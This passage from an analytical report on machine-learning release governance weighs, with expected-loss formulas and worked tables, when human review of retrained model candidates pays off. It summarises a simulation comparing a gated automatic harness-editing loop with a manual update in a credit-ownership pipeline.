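Without a review, a harmful version goes live with probability p · g, so the expected loss is p · g · L per candidate. With a review, it falls to p · g · h · L. The review therefore pays if the difference exceeds its costs:

p · g · (1 − h) · L > S + R

S is the additional loss from staleness while good candidates wait, and R is the cost of the reviewer's time. L serves the same purpose as materiality in the US banking guidance, but it is an amount of money rather than a category.

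The following figures are illustrative. If p is 0.05 and g is 0.2, one candidate in 100 is harmful and passes the gate. The review delays an update by five days at $500 a day and takes $600 of a reviewer's time, for a total of $3,100.

| Loss from a bad release (L) | Reviewer's miss rate (h) | Loss prevented per candidate | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.3 | $1,400 | −$1,700 |
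| $1,000,000 | 0.3 | $7,000 | $3,900 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.8 | $2,000 | −$1,100 |

With an h of 0.3, the review pays for itself if a bad release costs more than about $443,000. In the last row, automation bias leads the reviewer to accept most of what the gate has passed, so the review costs more than it saves even though the stakes are high. If a bad release costs $1 million, the reviewer has to catch at least 31% of the harmful candidates that the gate missed for the review to pay for itself.

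A firm can easily underestimate h by using the reviewer's overall miss rate. Suppose the firm tests a reviewer on 100 harmful candidates, and the gate and the reviewer each catch 80. The reviewer's overall miss rate is 0.2. But if the gate also rejected 74 of the reviewer's 80 catches, the reviewer caught only six of the 20 candidates that the gate missed, so h is 0.7. The review would then prevent $3,000 of loss in the million-dollar case, slightly less than it costs.

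L depends partly on how quickly the firm notices a bad release. If a harmful version costs $20,000 a day, the loss reaches $200,000 after 10 days and $1 million after 50. Faster detection and rollback could therefore move the firm from the second row of the table to the first, making the review unnecessary. This works only if the harm builds up gradually and the labels arrive soon enough to reveal it.

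### The cost of rejecting good candidates

Reviewers also reject some good candidates, which leaves the incumbent in service until the next retrain. Let r be the share of good candidates that the gate rejects, f the share of the remaining good ones that the reviewer rejects, and M the loss from missing a good update. The rule becomes

p · g · (1 − h) · L > S + R + (1 − p) · (1 − r) · f · M

If the next candidate arrives in 30 days and an outdated model costs $500 a day, M is $15,000. With an r of 0.1 and an f of 0.05, mistaken rejections add about $640 per candidate. If the reviewer rejects 30% of good candidates instead, they add about $3,850. This brings the full cost of the review to about $6,950, which almost cancels the $7,000 benefit in the million-dollar case.

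The same figures give an expected loss per candidate for several arrangements, with h at 0.3 and f at 0.05:

| Arrangement | L = $200,000 | L = $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip this month's update | $14,250 | $14,250 |
| Release without any check | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Release if the gate passes it | $3,425 | $11,425 |
| Gate, then review of every candidate that passes | $5,766 | $8,166 |
| Gate, then review of the riskiest fifth | $3,053 | $6,573 |

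When a bad release costs $200,000, even releasing an update without a check is better on average than skipping it. When a bad release costs $1 million, skipping the update is much safer than releasing it without a check, but either arrangement with a gate is better than skipping.

The last row, a shared arrangement, has the lowest loss in both columns, but only on the assumption that software can select a fifth of the candidates, perhaps those that change many predictions, and that this fifth contains 80% of the harmful ones the gate missed. Reviewing them costs a fifth as much as reviewing everything, about $750 per candidate produced. In the $200,000 case, the selection has to contain at least 53% of the missed harmful candidates to do better than the gate alone. A random fifth would contain only 20% of them and would not be worth reviewing on these figures. Whether to share the decision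 therefore depends on how well the software identifies doubtful candidates, one of the questions that Nirujan and colleagues found unsettled.

The calculation differs from the utility formula for the Retrain-Alert-Rollback system, which counts correct predictions and the cost of each action but doesn't include a reviewer who can make mistakes. It also differs from the formulas for deciding when to retrain, because it starts once a candidate model exists.

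### An automatic loop against a manual update

Direct comparisons between software and people are rare. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) comes closest, with a simulation of checks on company owners in a credit pipeline. The software changes its harness (the instructions, tool calls and checks around a model) but not the model's weights, so the study covers automatic updating without retraining.

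Each simulated alert concerns an owner whose name matches an official list, a critical news story or a list of politicians. The software should flag the owner if that type of match counts and the owner holds at least 25% of the first company in the chain. After 70% of the 23,000 alerts, a supervisor reinterprets the rule by raising the ownership threshold, excluding some types of match, or requiring the software to multiply the stakes along a chain of companies. Under the last interpretation, someone who owns 60% of a company that owns half of the borrower has a stake of 30%. In all three cases, the old harness flags too many people.

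The automatic loop proposes small edits first, then tries replacing the whole check if these keep failing. A gate accepts a change only if it significantly reduces the type of error that prompted it and spoils no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current harness gets right. In the manual alternative, an engineer installs the correct harness after 2,000 more alerts. The study counts excess errors, meaning errors beyond those of a system that had the correct harness from the moment the rule changed. The table gives the averages over ten runs. The last column is a rough calculation from the study's results, assuming that errors build up evenly until the engineer acts:

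| Change in the rule | Gated loop | Manual update | Delay at which the two would tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold, medium severity | 82 | 295 | About 560 alerts |
| Fewer types of match, medium severity | 236 | 455 | About 1,040 alerts |
| Stakes along the chain, medium severity | 228 | 293 | About 1,560 alerts |
| Stakes along the chain, high severity | 500 | 408 | About 2,450 alerts |

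The automatic loop did better at medium severity in all three families, but the engineer's delay of 2,000 alerts was assumed rather than measured. An engineer with a delay of 500 alerts would have beaten the loop in every row. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the comparison depends entirely on this delay.

The loop did worse in the high-severity case because its gate was too strict. The simulation randomly reverses 2% of outcomes to represent execution errors. The correct replacement harness changed so many results that these random errors often pushed it over the 0.5% limit. The gate rejected this harness 24 times, and the loop recovered in only five of the ten runs. With a limit of 1%, the loop recovered in all ten and still accepted no harmful change. A person who understood the new rule might have recognised the correct replacement, but the study did not test this.

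The gate was still essential. Without it, the loop accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Analysts checked every flagged owner but only 5% of those the software cleared, so they saw the false alarms but few of the missed owners. As a result, the ungated loop came to flag fewer people. Across 90 runs it accepted 550 changes, 309 of them harmful, and in 49 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the owners it should have flagged. With the gate, the loop accepted 144 changes, none of them harmful.

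For example, one rejected proposal from the loop was to ignore matches with official lists. On the gate's test cases, this would have removed 287 false alarms and added only four, but it would also have introduced errors in 864 cases, almost 13% of those the current harness got right.

The automatic arrangement still needed a person to write the supervisor's new interpretation as a rule that could relabel the old test cases. When Akhtyamov left the old labels in place, the gate rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the correct harness 470 times. A mistake in the new rule would have made the loop's decisions just as wrong.

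The simulation made success easier than it would be in a bank. It used no language model; it generated proposals by randomly searching a fixed list of edits, and its library of replacement checks contained the correct one. The test for harmful changes used cases from the same stream as the gate's own cases, so a change that passed one set would almost always pass the other. The most important limitation for assessing human approval is that no person reviewed the loop's proposals. The study compared software that finds a correction with an engineer who writes one, and did not test whether a reviewer would have improved the automatic loop.

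### What an expected loss leaves out

Very different risks can have the same expected loss. A one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $10,000, but the second could bankrupt a small lender. Irreversible harm, such as a patient's death, is even harder to express as an average because rolling back the model cannot undo it. A hospital could first set a limit on the chance of such harm, then compare costs only among the arrangements that stay within it.

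**Unequal harm** does not show up in a total either. Suppose a new credit model wrongly rejects 100 fewer applicants from a large group and 60 more from a small one. It makes 40 fewer mistakes overall, but the small group is worse off. Delay can also harm groups unequally. If the incumbent already serves the small group badly, its members bear most of the staleness loss while a better version waits for approval. A firm can estimate L and S separately for each group, but it still has to decide how to weigh harm to one group against benefit to another.

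Shared failures matter to an organisation with many models. Suppose a bank has 50 models, each with a 1% chance of a bad release in a given month. On average, it has one bad release every two months. If the failures are independent, five or more models will fail together in about one month in 7,000. If all 50 depend on the same faulty labels and the same gate, they could all fail together once every 100 months on average. The average number of bad releases is the same, but the bank may be able to handle one broken model at a time and not 50 at once. A single reviewer with a mistaken idea about the labels could cause the same kind of failure.

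Finally, the firm may have **no reliable value for p**. With g at 0.2, h at 0.3 and L at $1 million, a $3,100 review pays if p is above about 2.2%. If the firm knows only that p is between 1% and 10%, it can't tell whether the review is worth its cost. Even after 24 monthly releases without a harmful one, the true rate could be as high as about 12%, using the usual 95% limit. To show that the rate is below 1%, the firm would need about 300 clean releases, or 25 years of monthly updates, and drift would probably change the rate long before then.

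The rule also leaves out what a team learns. A reviewer who discovers that refunds are being counted as fraud can add a test for it, which lowers the gate's miss rate in every later cycle. The first such discovery may be worth far more than preventing the one bad release.

### What an organisation should record

Most of the unknowns in the rule become easier to estimate if a firm keeps suitable records from the start:

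| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Later performance of every candidate, including rejected ones that run without affecting users | Estimate p and find mistaken rejections |
| The gate's verdict, and the reviewer's own verdict before seeing it | Estimate g, h, r and f |
| Dates on which each candidate was ready, approved and released | Calculate the staleness loss |
| Hours spent on reviews and alerts | Calculate the cost of people's time |
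| Time from a bad release to its discovery and rollback | Estimate L |
| Errors and their costs for each affected group | Find unequal harm |
| Labels, data sources and test sets that several models share | Find possible shared failures |
| The name of the person who decided, and the reason | Learn which faults only people notice |

Many teams would have to change their habits to do this. In their literature review, Nirujan and colleagues describe a study of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Developers mainly logged training metrics and system performance, and rarely kept results for subgroups. In a second study, of 53,925 open-source projects, developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments much more widely than drift monitoring or checks after release.

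Any mistakes in the labels also end up in the records. One monitoring project for medical imaging uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports, then compares them with the imaging model's predictions. This avoids waiting for doctors to label every scan, but a misread report can make a sound model look wrong, so local staff investigate the disagreements. NIST recommends documenting any risk that an organisation cannot measure. For p, that could mean recording a plausible range instead of a single figure.

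With enough models, a company could measure the value of human approval directly by choosing at random which of the candidates that pass its gate a person reviews. Suppose 1% of these candidates are harmful and would go live without review, and review would reduce that to 0.3%. The company would need about 2,100 reviewed and 2,100 unreviewed candidates for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 200 candidates pass the gate each week, the experiment would take about 21 weeks. A bank with one model, retrained monthly, would need about 350 years, so it would have to test its reviewers on archived candidates with known faults instead.
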